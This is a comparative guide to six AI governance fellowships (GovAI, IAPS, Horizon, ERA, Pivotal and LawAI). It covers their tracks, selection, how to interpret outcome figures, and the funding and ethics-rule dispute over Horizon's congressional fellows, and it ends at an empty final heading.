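# Choosing an AI governance fellowship: GovAI, IAPS, Horizon, ERA, Pivotal and LawAI

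## The six programmes and how to compare them

AI governance is the work of deciding what rules the makers and users of advanced AI must follow, and checking that they follow them. Some people in the field draft or enforce those rules. Others research what the rules should be, or run organisations that try to influence them. They work for governments, think tanks, universities and AI companies. In the United States, the government employers are congressional offices, federal agencies and state legislatures, according to 80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI policy in the US government*.

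Many people get their first such job through a fellowship, a paid, fixed-term post meant to train someone for a field and bring them into it. Fellows who start together form a cohort. In most programmes each fellow has a mentor (GovAI uses the term "supervisor"), an expert who guides the fellow's project. The six organisations compared here have quite different origins, which still influence the kind of fellow they look for.

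The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank that began at Yale University in 2016 and is now independent, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. Its three-month fellowships are open to people early in their careers and to experienced professionals moving from neighbouring fields.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a nonpartisan think tank concerned with AI, national security and geopolitics. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* does not list a founding year for the institute. The fellowship is for professionals who want a career in AI policy, and it does not require technical expertise or policy experience.

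The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonpartisan nonprofit founded in 2022 and based in Washington, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). It looks for people with expertise in AI, biotechnology or another technology who want to use that expertise in US public service, so some of its fellows do not work on AI.

ERA trains researchers in Cambridge, England. It spun off from the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, a university project that started in April 2021, as its founders explained in *Announcing ERA*. ERA takes people from any country and career stage who want to research AI safety or governance.

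Pivotal Research began as the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, which was running by 2021. In 2024 it took its present name and moved its fellowship to London (*Announcing the Pivotal Research Fellowship* gives the reasons). Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) note in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* that any adult can apply and that past fellows have ranged from first-year undergraduates to professionals without a degree.

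The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a think tank that works on legal questions about AI. It grew out of a group that met at Harvard Law School in 2019, according to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. Its fellowships are for people with a background in law, from final-year students to professors.

The table shows each programme's most recent terms as of 6 December 2026. Horizon's terms come from a Binghamton University notice to its own students, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*.

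| Programme and intake | Length | Place | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, Summer 2027 | 3 months | London or Washington | Research; applied projects in London only |
| IAPS, Spring 2027 | 3 months | Washington, London or remote | Research or applied projects |
| Horizon, 2027 | 6 months (junior fellows) or 12 months, renewable | Washington | Placement |
| ERA, January 2027 | 10 weeks | Cambridge, UK | Research |
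| Pivotal, third quarter of 2026 | 9 weeks | London | Research |
| LawAI (EU Law), Summer 2027 | 10 weeks | Cambridge, UK | Legal research |

### Research tracks, applied tracks and placements

The work in the last column is easier to sort by three questions than by a programme's title: who chooses the task, who directs the work from day to day, and who uses the result.

On a research track, the fellow chooses a question, alone or with a mentor, and then runs the project, usually with a weekly meeting to keep it on course. The main product is a piece of research or policy analysis. In the London programme described in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, for example, fellows pick their own topic and may produce a report, a journal article, an op-ed or a blog post. Typically nobody has commissioned the work, so the fellow is free to follow the question but also has to find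 a reader who can act on the answer.

An applied track consists of practical projects in policy engagement, events, operations or communications, and somebody usually wants the result. GovAI or a partner organisation pitches the projects for the Winter 2027 intake. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists partners including the AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Earlier applied fellows have organised a series of events, planned the outreach of an AI safety organisation and designed a training programme for policymakers. The partner receives the finished work but does not employ the fellow, who works from GovAI's office and runs the project much as a research fellow would. IAPS says that fellows on both its tracks work independently and meet weekly with a mentor and a manager.

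A placement is a full-time post inside a host organisation, which directs and uses the work while the fellowship pays the fellow. The host may be a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Horizon fellows decide which hosts to approach, but they have little say over their work after that. Under the 2027 terms that Binghamton University reprints, the host fully supervises and directs it. A fellow in a Senate committee office might spend a week preparing a hearing on a topic they would never have chosen to research, and publish nothing from it.

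A GovAI fellow may spend three months writing a journal article or three months running events, and the same goes for IAPS. The two programmes also use the word "applied" differently. For Summer 2027, GovAI steers anyone who wants to do policy-focused research, or to explain research to policymakers, towards the research track, because its researchers do their own policy engagement. At IAPS, former fellows on the applied track have run policy workshops and worked on policy memos. Someone who likes writing memos for officials may therefore belong on the research track at GovAI but the applied track at IAPS.

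The answers can also change from one intake to the next. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* offered applied fellows projects "of their choice", while the Winter 2027 notice describes projects that GovAI or its partners pitch. The change may be smaller than the wording suggests, since partners had already submitted projects for that summer's cohort. Applicants who rely on a former fellow's account should still check it against the current notice.

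ERA and Horizon use "track" to mean different things. ERA's three tracks are subjects (technical, governance, and a mixture of the two called technical governance), and fellows on all of them do research. Horizon's three tracks are kinds of host: the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. A Horizon fellowship at a think tank is a placement because the think tank decides what the fellow's analysis is about. The fellow may well write policy analysis all day, though, which would look like a research track to an outsider.

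LawAI sits close to another border. Its EU Law fellows can develop a project of their own with a mentor, but they can also take up an existing one or do legal research for projects that the staff lead. In that last case the staff are the first users of the result, and the fellow's position is nearer to that of a junior colleague. (How much freedom each research programme really gives is a matter for the next section.)

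### How to read an outcome figure

All these organisations describe what their former fellows do now, mostly by naming employers. Such lists show where a fellowship can lead, but not how often it leads there. For example, ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names fewer than thirty people in relevant jobs, out of more than 200 whom ERA has supported. That total also includes fellows who worked on risks other than AI. *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (nandini, 2023) reported that ERA's fellows were still working on biosecurity, climate and nuclear risk as well as AI in 2023.

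The available percentages are of two kinds, which are easy to confuse. A matching rate is the share of selected fellows who find a host organisation. Horizon reports a rate of nearly 100% in the 2027 notice. This figure is useful to someone about to resign from a job, because it indicates the risk of winning a fellowship and then finding no host. It does not measure what happens after the placement ends, and it does not apply to research tracks, where the offer includes a place.

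A retention rate is the share of former fellows who go on to work in the field. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles. Before giving a retention rate any weight, a reader needs to know which fellows it counts, when they were counted, and what they would have done without the fellowship.

Figures on what alumni do next can vary a good deal depending on who is counted. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the widest count so far, covering 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes, including GovAI (118 people), ERA (84), Pivotal (67) and IAPS (12). About 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. But Clay could only count people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field have less reason to mention it. Clay also judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety,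 and calls the result directional. About a third of the profiles come from MATS, a large fellowship mainly for technical safety research. The 80% is therefore a fair first guess for the whole group of programmes, but not a rate for GovAI or Pivotal individually. Horizon and LawAI are not in the data.

The date of each figure matters because people leave the field. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which assessed Horizon for donors some years ago, found that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service, but considered it too early to judge the effect on careers. The figure is now "over 90%". A larger group with more years behind it will have lost a few people, so the drop need not mean the programme has got worse. Horizon also counts alumni who moved into a policy role after the fellowship, which could include someone who left a year later, while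 Clay tried to count those working in the field now. Comparing 90% with 80% therefore doesn't show that Horizon does better.

The remaining question, what alumni would have done without the programme, is the hardest. Suppose a fellowship has 30 alumni, 27 of whom work in the field, so it advertises a retention rate of 90%. If 21 of the 27 would have entered the field anyway, because they already had the right degree and contacts and were applying for jobs, the programme changed the path of 27 − 21 = 6 people, or 20% of its alumni. The 90% figure is accurate, but it would be the same if the programme had changed nobody's path.

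Those 21 people represent the selection effect, the part of alumni success that comes from whom a programme admits rather than what it does for them. This effect is likely to be large here. Häberli and colleagues state that Pivotal typically accepts around 3% of applicants, and a group picked that carefully would probably do well after almost any nine-week programme. In a survey of MATS alumni, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, interprets this as a sign that such people would probably have entered the field anyway.

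Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside AI safety, audited 17 talent programmes, including ERA and Horizon. None had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected, and only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims. Without the response rate, readers can't judge how far a reported figure might be from the true one. If only 20 of the 30 invented alumni had answered, and 18 of those worked in the field, the programme could report 90%, but the true share could be anywhere from 60% (18 of 30) to 93% (28 of 30).

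Thomas-Walters proposes a remedy that would take little work. Programmes score their applicants, so they could look up what became of those who only just missed the cut. If 70% of these near-misses in the invented case had entered the field, against 90% of the fellows, the 20-point gap would be a rough estimate of the programme's effect. Cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data. Clay found that about a fifth of fellows had done more than one fellowship, so a near-miss at one programme may well join another. The comparison would then measure the fellowship against the next best one, which is arguably more useful to somebody choosing between six.

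Not everyone agrees that changed paths are the right thing to count. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that MATS mainly aims to get strong people into the field sooner, and some of the 21 might have needed another year on their own. Another reader noted that a competitive fellowship saves employers from having to screen candidates. A retention rate doesn't measure either of these real benefits. Thomas-Walters would add a stricter test, which is whether the employer could have hired someone equally good instead. That test matters to funders, who want the whole field to grow, but an applicant can instead ask whether they look more like the 21 or the 6. Someone with a law degree, two publications and a standing offer from a think tank has less to gain from any of these programmes than the alumni pages suggest, while someone who knows nobody in the field may have more to gain.

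## Research fellowships: who sets the question and what the fellow produces

The research programmes differ most in how much say the fellow has over the question. GovAI gives fellows the most freedom, followed by ERA, Pivotal and then IAPS, where the question usually comes from a mentor's existing work. LawAI is harder to rank because its questions are all legal and its three tracks allow different amounts of freedom.

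### From an open choice to a mentor's project

GovAI's research fellows can arrive without a topic. According to GovAI, fellows in the Winter 2027 intake spend the first two of twelve weeks exploring the field, then settle on a proposal with input from their mentor, which leaves ten weeks for research and writing. They can choose almost any subject in AI governance. GovAI's staff and affiliates cover risk management, the regulation of the most advanced models, the economics of AI, forecasting and relations between the United States and China. Fellows in Washington have the same choice, but GovAI focuses that programme on how AI policy gets made in the American political system, and wants fellows from different political backgrounds.

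Calvin Duff's project illustrates what fellows can do when they choose their own question. Duff had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, partly in Hong Kong, and used a GovAI winter fellowship to study how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. An organisation would probably not have commissioned this from a newcomer, and few newcomers could have done it. Duff then became a senior fellow at IAPS, in the cohort introduced in *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* describes some fellows who extended earlier work and others who moved into subjects entirely new to them.

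ERA admits fellows before settling their projects. Once the January 2027 cohort is complete, staff help fellows develop their ideas and match each of them with a mentor, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. Fellows can pursue their own ideas, but only if an available mentor can guide the project. Governance fellows work on international cooperation, regulation and the accountability of AI companies. A separate technical governance stream covers ways to check that companies follow the rules, such as audits and hardware that lets outsiders verify how a developer is using it. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes Darryl Slabe's study of corporate criminal liability for dangerous AI development and Anastasia Gnatenko's work on a design for reporting AI incidents in British public services.

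ERA expects fellows to complete a research project, and many alumni have since published in journals or at conferences. Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, studied what the United Nations could do in AI governance and, together with people from UN University and the Simon Institute, wrote the report *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*. Dennis later became a research scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft, according to ERA.

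Pivotal used to choose fellows first and then find them mentors, as ERA does. In *Applications Open*, Häberli and Tilman (2025) announced that applicants would instead apply to one or more named mentors, each with a research direction already in mind. The change was meant to give projects a clear scope from the start, under people who had thought carefully about which contributions would be most valuable. Applicants therefore make the main choice before the fellowship begins, when they pick a mentor. For the cohort of early 2026, the options included strategies for middle powers, legal tests of AI models and the geopolitics of superintelligence. Applicants could still ask Pivotal to match them with a mentor, but Häberli and Tilman advised anyone who wanted that to apply to ERA as well. Fellows usually produce a paper or policy brief, most often of 10 to 20 pages, and Häberli and colleagues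 note that fellows keep ownership of their research.

The Spring 2027 notice from IAPS seems inconsistent about how much its research fellows decide. In the description of the research track, fellow and mentor scope a question together in the first weeks, and the fellow then leads the analysis and writing. But in its answers to common questions, IAPS says it typically places fellows in a mentor's existing workstream and accepts only a limited number of independent proposals per cohort. Most likely, the mentor's work determines the subject and the fellow shapes a question within it. Applicants who want to bring their own project can say so on the form, but IAPS will expect them to have the skills to run it independently.

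IAPS's main subjects include chip export controls, technology for verifying what AI developers are doing, and cyberattacks that use AI. Fellows on the research track aim to produce something publishable. Dave Banerjee, for example, wrote a report on AI integrity, which means making sure nobody has tampered with an AI system or given it secret loyalties. One of IAPS's research leads works on the same subject, and IAPS has since hired Banerjee as a researcher.

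### LawAI's three tracks

Fellows on all three LawAI tracks can write their own report or law review article, or support staff projects, as long as the topic fits the institute's research priorities. The tracks differ in the law they cover and whom they admit.

LawAI's US track deals with American law and policy, and applicants need formal US legal study or comparable professional experience. LawAI says the track's Summer 2027 fellows have a good deal of discretion over the form of their work, so one might write a law review article and another a policy brief on a similar topic. The EU Law track is mostly about interpreting and enforcing the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, for the most capable models. Its fellows have somewhat less discretion because the EU team's priorities shape both the topic and the type of output.

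Legal Frontiers is the track for new legal ideas. For Summer 2027, its two main subjects are law-following AI (systems designed to obey the law) and what automated government would mean for the rule of law. It is also the only track realistically open to people from other fields, such as economics, history or computer science, if they can explain how their research would improve law or policy. It seems to have become less open to them, since LawAI made legal experience optional for the winter 2026 edition but expects most successful applicants for Summer 2027 to have a strong legal background. Anyone who wants to do technical research must also find their own qualified technical supervisor, which is hard without contacts in the field.

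LawAI gives lawyers from outside the EU two different rules for its EU Law track. The track's notice lists experience of EU law as desirable but not essential, while LawAI generally advises that applicants should have studied or worked in the jurisdiction. LawAI has been flexible at least once, giving a winter fellowship with its EU team to Prakriti Bandhan, who qualified in India and took a master's in law at Cambridge. Bandhan analysed the definition of "risk" in the AI Act, then joined ERA's summer 2026 cohort to work on a more practical problem, the criteria an AI company should use to decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable.

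LawAI's winter fellowship continues, but apparently only for EU law. That cohort runs from 1 February to 9 April 2027, and applications closed on 12 October 2026. For the US and Legal Frontiers tracks, LawAI still lists the first winter edition, which ran from January to May 2026, so summer is the safer plan for applicants to those tracks.

### Choosing a question or joining a mentor's work

Fellows who choose their own question practise a skill that researchers need throughout their careers, and they find out whether they are good at it. It is hard to learn to tell an important question from a merely interesting one by carrying out somebody else's plan. One of GovAI's four criteria for selecting fellows is judgement, meaning a sense of which research directions matter and which are feasible. A free choice also lets fellows use expertise that no mentor has, as Duff did.

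One objection to letting newcomers choose their own question is that they often don't know what others have already tried or which decisions officials are about to take. GovAI fellows have two weeks to find out, and a poor choice wastes the other ten. Pivotal switched to choosing mentors first because of concerns like these. GovAI's mentors and research managers can steer a fellow away from a bad idea, but doing so makes the fellowship less of a test of the fellow's own judgement.

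The attraction of joining a mentor's work is that somebody already wants the answer. The best evidence comes from IAPS, which described what all twelve members of its first cohort, in 2024, worked on and did next. Three of them did projects with The Future Society, a think tank. Amin Oueslati and Jonathan Schmidt worked on the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, and Tereza Zoumpalova led a public consultation ahead of the Paris AI summit. The Future Society then hired all three. This is a small sample, and the think tank may have been looking for staff anyway and used the projects as a trial. Still, a three-month trial with an organisation that is hiring is very useful to someone who wants a job.

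But a fellow can finish a good report on a mentor's topic and still have no evidence that they could have found the topic themselves. They also depend on the mentor's priorities being right, and the mentor may turn out to be the only person who reads the report. These drawbacks seem smaller than the risk of spending most of a short fellowship on the wrong question, so joining a mentor's work is probably the safer choice for somebody new to the field. The argument is weaker for people who arrive with unusual expertise, or with a question that experts have already told them is worth asking.

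### Selection and the chance of a place

The table gives the steps that follow the application form.

| Programme and intake | Selection steps | Fellows per intake | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI research, Winter 2027 | Reasoning test, paid work test, interview, references | About 20 in Washington | Roughly 0.4% (estimate for 2025) |
| ERA, January 2027 | Two interviews, references | 24 in summer 2026 | About 20% reach the first interview |
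| Pivotal, third quarter of 2026 | Video interview, task for the chosen mentor, personal interview | About 25 | About 3% |
| IAPS, Spring 2027 | Written task and recorded interview, then live interview | Up to 45 on both tracks | Not given |
| LawAI, Summer 2027 | Interview answered in the applicant's own time, then live interview with a researcher | Not given | Not given |

GovAI's reasoning test is automated, takes about 20 minutes and goes only to applicants whose written application passes an initial review. Those who do well can move on to a paid, remote work test. Pivotal's task is specific to the mentor, so it tests whether the applicant could do that mentor's project. At IAPS, applicants who pass the general selection still need a mentor to agree to work with them.

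LawAI's application form takes 20 to 30 minutes, and ERA's essay questions take about two hours. Pivotal's main form should take most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor, so someone applying to three mentors might spend two and a half hours.

GovAI's acceptance rate was roughly 0.4% in both 2024 and 2025. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 18,000 applications for 2025 and two different counts of that year's fellows, 81 and 74, which imply a rate of 0.45% or 0.41%. The report also gives 9,700 applications for 2024 and describes 81 fellows as an increase of 125%, which implies 36 fellows in 2024 and a rate of 0.37%. GovAI added cohorts, so a place did not become harder to get even though applications nearly doubled. These rates are inexact because some people probably applied more than once, and some of the 2025 applicants were competing for places in 2026, when GovAI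 planned to host about 100 fellows.

Pivotal's 3% acceptance rate and cohort of 25 imply about 830 applicants (25 ÷ 0.03), far fewer than at GovAI. But an average rate is a poor guide to any one person's chances, since nobody knows how many of the 18,000 were serious candidates. Häberli and colleagues argue that rates of 1–5% shouldn't weigh heavily in the decision, and that applying is usually worth it for anyone whose background plausibly fits. That seems right, given how short the application forms are.

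### The other fellows

ERA and Pivotal admit technical safety researchers alongside governance fellows. Of the 24 people in ERA's summer 2026 cohort, seven worked on technical safety, eight on technical governance and nine on governance. Among the technical governance fellows, Mia Baker wrote labour policy recommendations for the UK, while Deeksha Dangwal looked for ways to detect that someone has trained a model to stop refusing requests. Pivotal covers a wider range of subjects, including risks where AI and biology overlap.

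For a governance fellow, this means sharing an office with people who build and test AI systems. A fellow drafting a rule that requires companies to test their models can ask them over lunch whether such a test would work. The drawback is that fewer colleagues will know how a ministry or regulator operates and be able to explain why a sensible rule would never be adopted.

GovAI and IAPS also take people with technical backgrounds, but mostly to work on policy. IAPS's 2026 cohort of 28 included a US Marine Corps pilot, an Australian official who had helped set up the country's AI safety institute, a bioengineer and a second-year undergraduate. Ten of the 28 were senior fellows. Fellows in a group like that get less help from their peers with technical problems than they would at ERA, but more contacts in government.

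### Extensions and later careers

Many fellows stay on after the standard end date. ERA offers its top fellows funded, full-time positions of six months or more, and Pivotal funds strong projects for up to six months. IAPS reports that more than half of its last cohort extended by 4 to 12 weeks. LawAI's EU fellows may get up to five extra weeks, but without a mentor in winter. GovAI's Winter 2027 notices list no extension, and its year-long research scholar post requires a separate application.

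An extension funds more research time for a fixed period, with no promise of a job afterwards. It can be very useful to a fellow who needs a few more months to publish or apply for jobs. A high extension rate could also mean that nine weeks is too short to finish a project, or that fellows have not yet found work.

Pivotal's extension figures need particular care. In November 2025 it announced that about 70% of recent fellows were continuing on funded extensions. However, Harvard FAS career services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*, a listing for the same intake, gives 70% as the share of extension applicants who got one. If 20 of 25 fellows had applied, 14 would have succeeded, or 56% of the cohort. By April 2026, Häberli and colleagues were reporting an acceptance rate of about 90% for extensions in the last cohort. This probably also refers to applicants,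 so it doesn't show that 90% of fellows stay on.

Extensions can also distort career figures, because a fellow on an extension still counts as working in the field. GovAI's figure largely avoids this by counting longer-term AI governance roles a year after the fellowship ended. About 60% of alumni were in one, and the rest were mostly in graduate study, temporary roles or other fields. GovAI counted people who had gone into AI safety more broadly among the rest, so its figure is stricter than the 80% in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and more useful to someone who wants a governance job, although the selection effect applies equally to both.

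Clay's data also suggest that ERA comes earlier in a career than the others. About 20% of its fellows did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 15% at Pivotal and 10% at GovAI, and there were 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI. A second fellowship may be a step up or a sign that the first did not lead to a job, and the data don't show which.

Fellows' reports are favourable, but the programmes publish most of them. In one of ERA's twelve published testimonials, a 2023 fellow says it is highly likely that they would not have their current position without the fellowship. Pivotal's fellows rate its quality at 8.8 out of 10, a score that Häberli and colleagues themselves warn is easy to game. Clay's count and Thomas-Walters's audit are the main outside evidence, but neither measured how much difference a research fellowship makes. Applicants can get a less filtered view by writing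 to former fellows, many of whom ERA and IAPS list by name along with their projects.

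## Placements and applied projects: working inside an institution

Of the six organisations, only Horizon runs a fellowship that consists of placements. GovAI and IAPS offer applied projects alongside their research tracks.

### How the 2027 Horizon Fellowship works

Applications to Horizon closed on 30 August 2026. According to the terms reprinted by Binghamton University, the selection process consists of written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

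The new fellows train remotely and part-time from January to March 2027, so they can keep a job or finish a degree. They learn how the federal government works and practise policy analysis and memo writing. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on technology policy.

Matching follows in April and May. Horizon introduces fellows to the hosts they choose to approach, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Each host decides whom to take, so matching is in effect a second round of selection. Most fellows receive several offers.

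Horizon placements usually start in the summer, and Rutgers University tells its students that fellows must be able to start full-time by August 2027. Horizon pays a salary only once the placement begins, which may be more than six months after the offer, so fellows need another income until then. They also accept the fellowship without knowing which office they will work in.

### Tracks and levels

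Applicants choose between the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. Executive-branch fellows work in departments and agencies that carry out policy, such as the Department of Commerce or the State Department. One fellow, a data scientist, joined the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The fellow studied whether those controls could reduce risks from combining AI with biology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

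A congressional fellow's work depends a lot on whether the host is a committee or a member's own office. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, explains that committee staff hold most of the technical knowledge and prepare briefings, which members' personal staff then adapt to the member's priorities. So a committee is probably the better host for a fellow who wants to study one subject in depth. Think tank fellows work outside government, at institutions such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Foundation for American Innovation.

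| Level, 2027 intake | Typical background | First term | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Less than 3 years of full-time work, no PhD | 6 months | Think tanks only |
| Fellow | 3 or more years of relevant work, or a PhD | 12 months | All three tracks |
| Senior fellow (new for 2027) | 12 or more years of work, including extensive leadership | 12 months | All three tracks |

Senior fellows will typically lead areas of work or advise senior decision-makers. Fellows may be able to renew for a second term, for up to two years in total, but the notice is ambiguous about whether this applies to junior fellows.

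Horizon gives no reason for sending juniors only to think tanks. One likely factor in Congress is the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), which defines a fellow as someone on an established mid-career education programme, a description that doesn't fit a recent graduate. This wouldn't explain why agencies are also closed to juniors, but the length of the placement may. Six months is a short time in a government office, especially if the post requires a security clearance, while a think tank can put a newcomer to work on a report in the first week.

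Applicants could mistake two other Horizon programmes for the main fellowship. The AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced people in executive-branch offices to work on AI security as soon as possible. Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026) gives typical experience as two to six years or more for fellows and ten to fifteen or more for senior fellows. Applications closed on 22 July 2026. The Career Accelerator is a part-time, remote programme without a placement, running from September 2026 to May 2027. Participants get a mentor, training and help with job applications. They can request up to $100,000 for costs such as an unpaid policy role or a move to Washington, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

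### What Horizon's figures count

The matching rate of nearly 100% counts selected fellows who found any host, whether or not it was the one they most wanted. An early 2026 job notice, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, put the rate at 100%. Perhaps a fellow or two has since failed to match, or perhaps Horizon now words the figure more carefully. Either way, the risk of ending up without a host looks small.

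The other figure, over 90%, is the share of alumni who moved into full-time roles in policy and government. Those roles need not involve AI, since Horizon also places biotechnology experts. The percentage is also based on a modest number of people. Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026, and some were probably still in their placements. If 60 had finished, "over 90%" would mean that at most five had gone elsewhere.

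Some of this success may come from the placement itself, because a host can try out a fellow for a year and then hire them, as the Senate Commerce Committee did with its AI fellow. Founders Pledge reports that all the fellows it interviewed felt Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence that Horizon does more than select people who would have entered public service anyway, though people tend to view a programme favourably when it has just found them a job.

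### The dispute over who pays

The most serious public criticism of Horizon came in October 2023, in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying through Horizon for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led on AI legislation alongside Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

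Open Philanthropy had a policy interest, since it had long focused on the threat that future AI might pose to human survival. It had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was more concerned that advice from people funded by Open Philanthropy would draw lawmakers away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and towards licensing rules that only the largest AI companies could meet.

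Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship does not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the organization had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still its consultants. Levine also denied that money motivated the funders, and Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Several congressional offices said that their own staff supervised the fellows or that the member of Congress made the decisions.

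These replies deal fairly well with the charge that a donor was directing congressional staff. They are less convincing on who gets chosen, because a funder has little need to instruct the people it pays if they already tend to agree with it. Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document which said that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also stressed ideological diversity and said that candidates did not need any particular worldview.

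Later reporting did not settle the matter. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, but this balance between parties does not show that fellows' views on AI risk are balanced too. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree about export controls and that some are sceptical of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement closely tied to Open Philanthropy. The newspaper also reported that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Banks's office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

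### The legal basis in agencies and in Congress

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in federal agencies, but it does not appear to let them pay fellows in congressional offices. Politico wrote that it covers both, and *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) and the Washington Examiner repeated this.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows an agency to take in staff from certain nonprofits for up to two years, and to extend the assignment by up to two more. The regulation in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2026) requires the agency to certify that the nonprofit is eligible, and the person to have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the organisation that sends them. Either organisation can end the assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice if possible.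 Horizon starts paying its fellows only when the placement begins, so it is unclear how a new fellow would meet the 90-day requirement. Horizon may have a way of doing so, or may use a different legal route for some placements, and fellows going to an agency could ask which applies to them.

The Act's definition of a federal agency, in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, includes the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not the offices of members of Congress or congressional committees. The government's personnel office can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, though a senator's office seems unlike the agencies listed. Fellows in Congress seem to depend instead on each chamber's ethics rules.

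The House has banned private support for its official work since 1977, with an exception for fellowships. According to the House Ethics Committee, a fellowship programme must mainly educate the fellow and must not give special interests an undue advantage. The fellow's duties must not benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In one example from the committee's manual, a pharmaceutical company may pay its scientist's salary while she works for the Science Committee, as long as she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

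Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021), the supervising senator decides whether a programme is mainly educational. The office must also file a quarterly report on each fellow whose pay comes from outside the government. The committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025) is a recent version of that form. POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* points out that Senate rules bar fellows from working on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them.

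Whether Horizon's fellows break these rules depends largely on what counts as an interest and whose interests count. The wording fits companies best. Horizon, the sponsor, says it takes no policy positions and has no obvious stake in an AI bill. Stretton's objection therefore holds only if the interests of Horizon's donors count too, and there are reasons to consider them. *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, Stretton's testimony to a House committee during the pandemic, described a fellow who had named a scientific association as the source of their pay when the money came from an industry group. About 14% of 442 Senate forms filed between 2016 and 2018 left the source blank, and the House kept no records of fellows. Prompt public disclosure of a fellow's sponsor and its main donors would let outsiders judge each case, and would be less drastic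 than keeping AI experts away from AI bills.

### Horizon's donors and the shortage of staff

Public records only partly show who funds Horizon now. Good Ventures, another nonprofit run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists about $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, through which people can give without being named in the filing. That money could have come from Moskovitz and Tuna or from people with different views. Horizon says its donors span the ideological spectrum, but it did not tell Politico in 2023 what share of its funding came from Open Philanthropy.

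Congress accepts outside help partly because it has so few AI specialists. In October 2026, Irwin found that apparently no House member had a personal aide working only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting what looked like the first. A Horizon fellow may therefore be the only person in an office with time to follow AI closely, which makes the post more attractive and the funding question more important.

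In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) blames the shortage of independent advice partly on the 1995 closure of the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised lawmakers on new technology. Six of the largest technology companies now employ roughly 360 lobbyists between them, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. Moran wants Congress to rebuild its own expertise. Stretton has also called for more money for congressional staff, and Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped programmes like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Until Congress hires more experts, an office that turns down fellows paid by outside organisations may rely more on lobbyists.

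### The applied tracks at GovAI and IAPS

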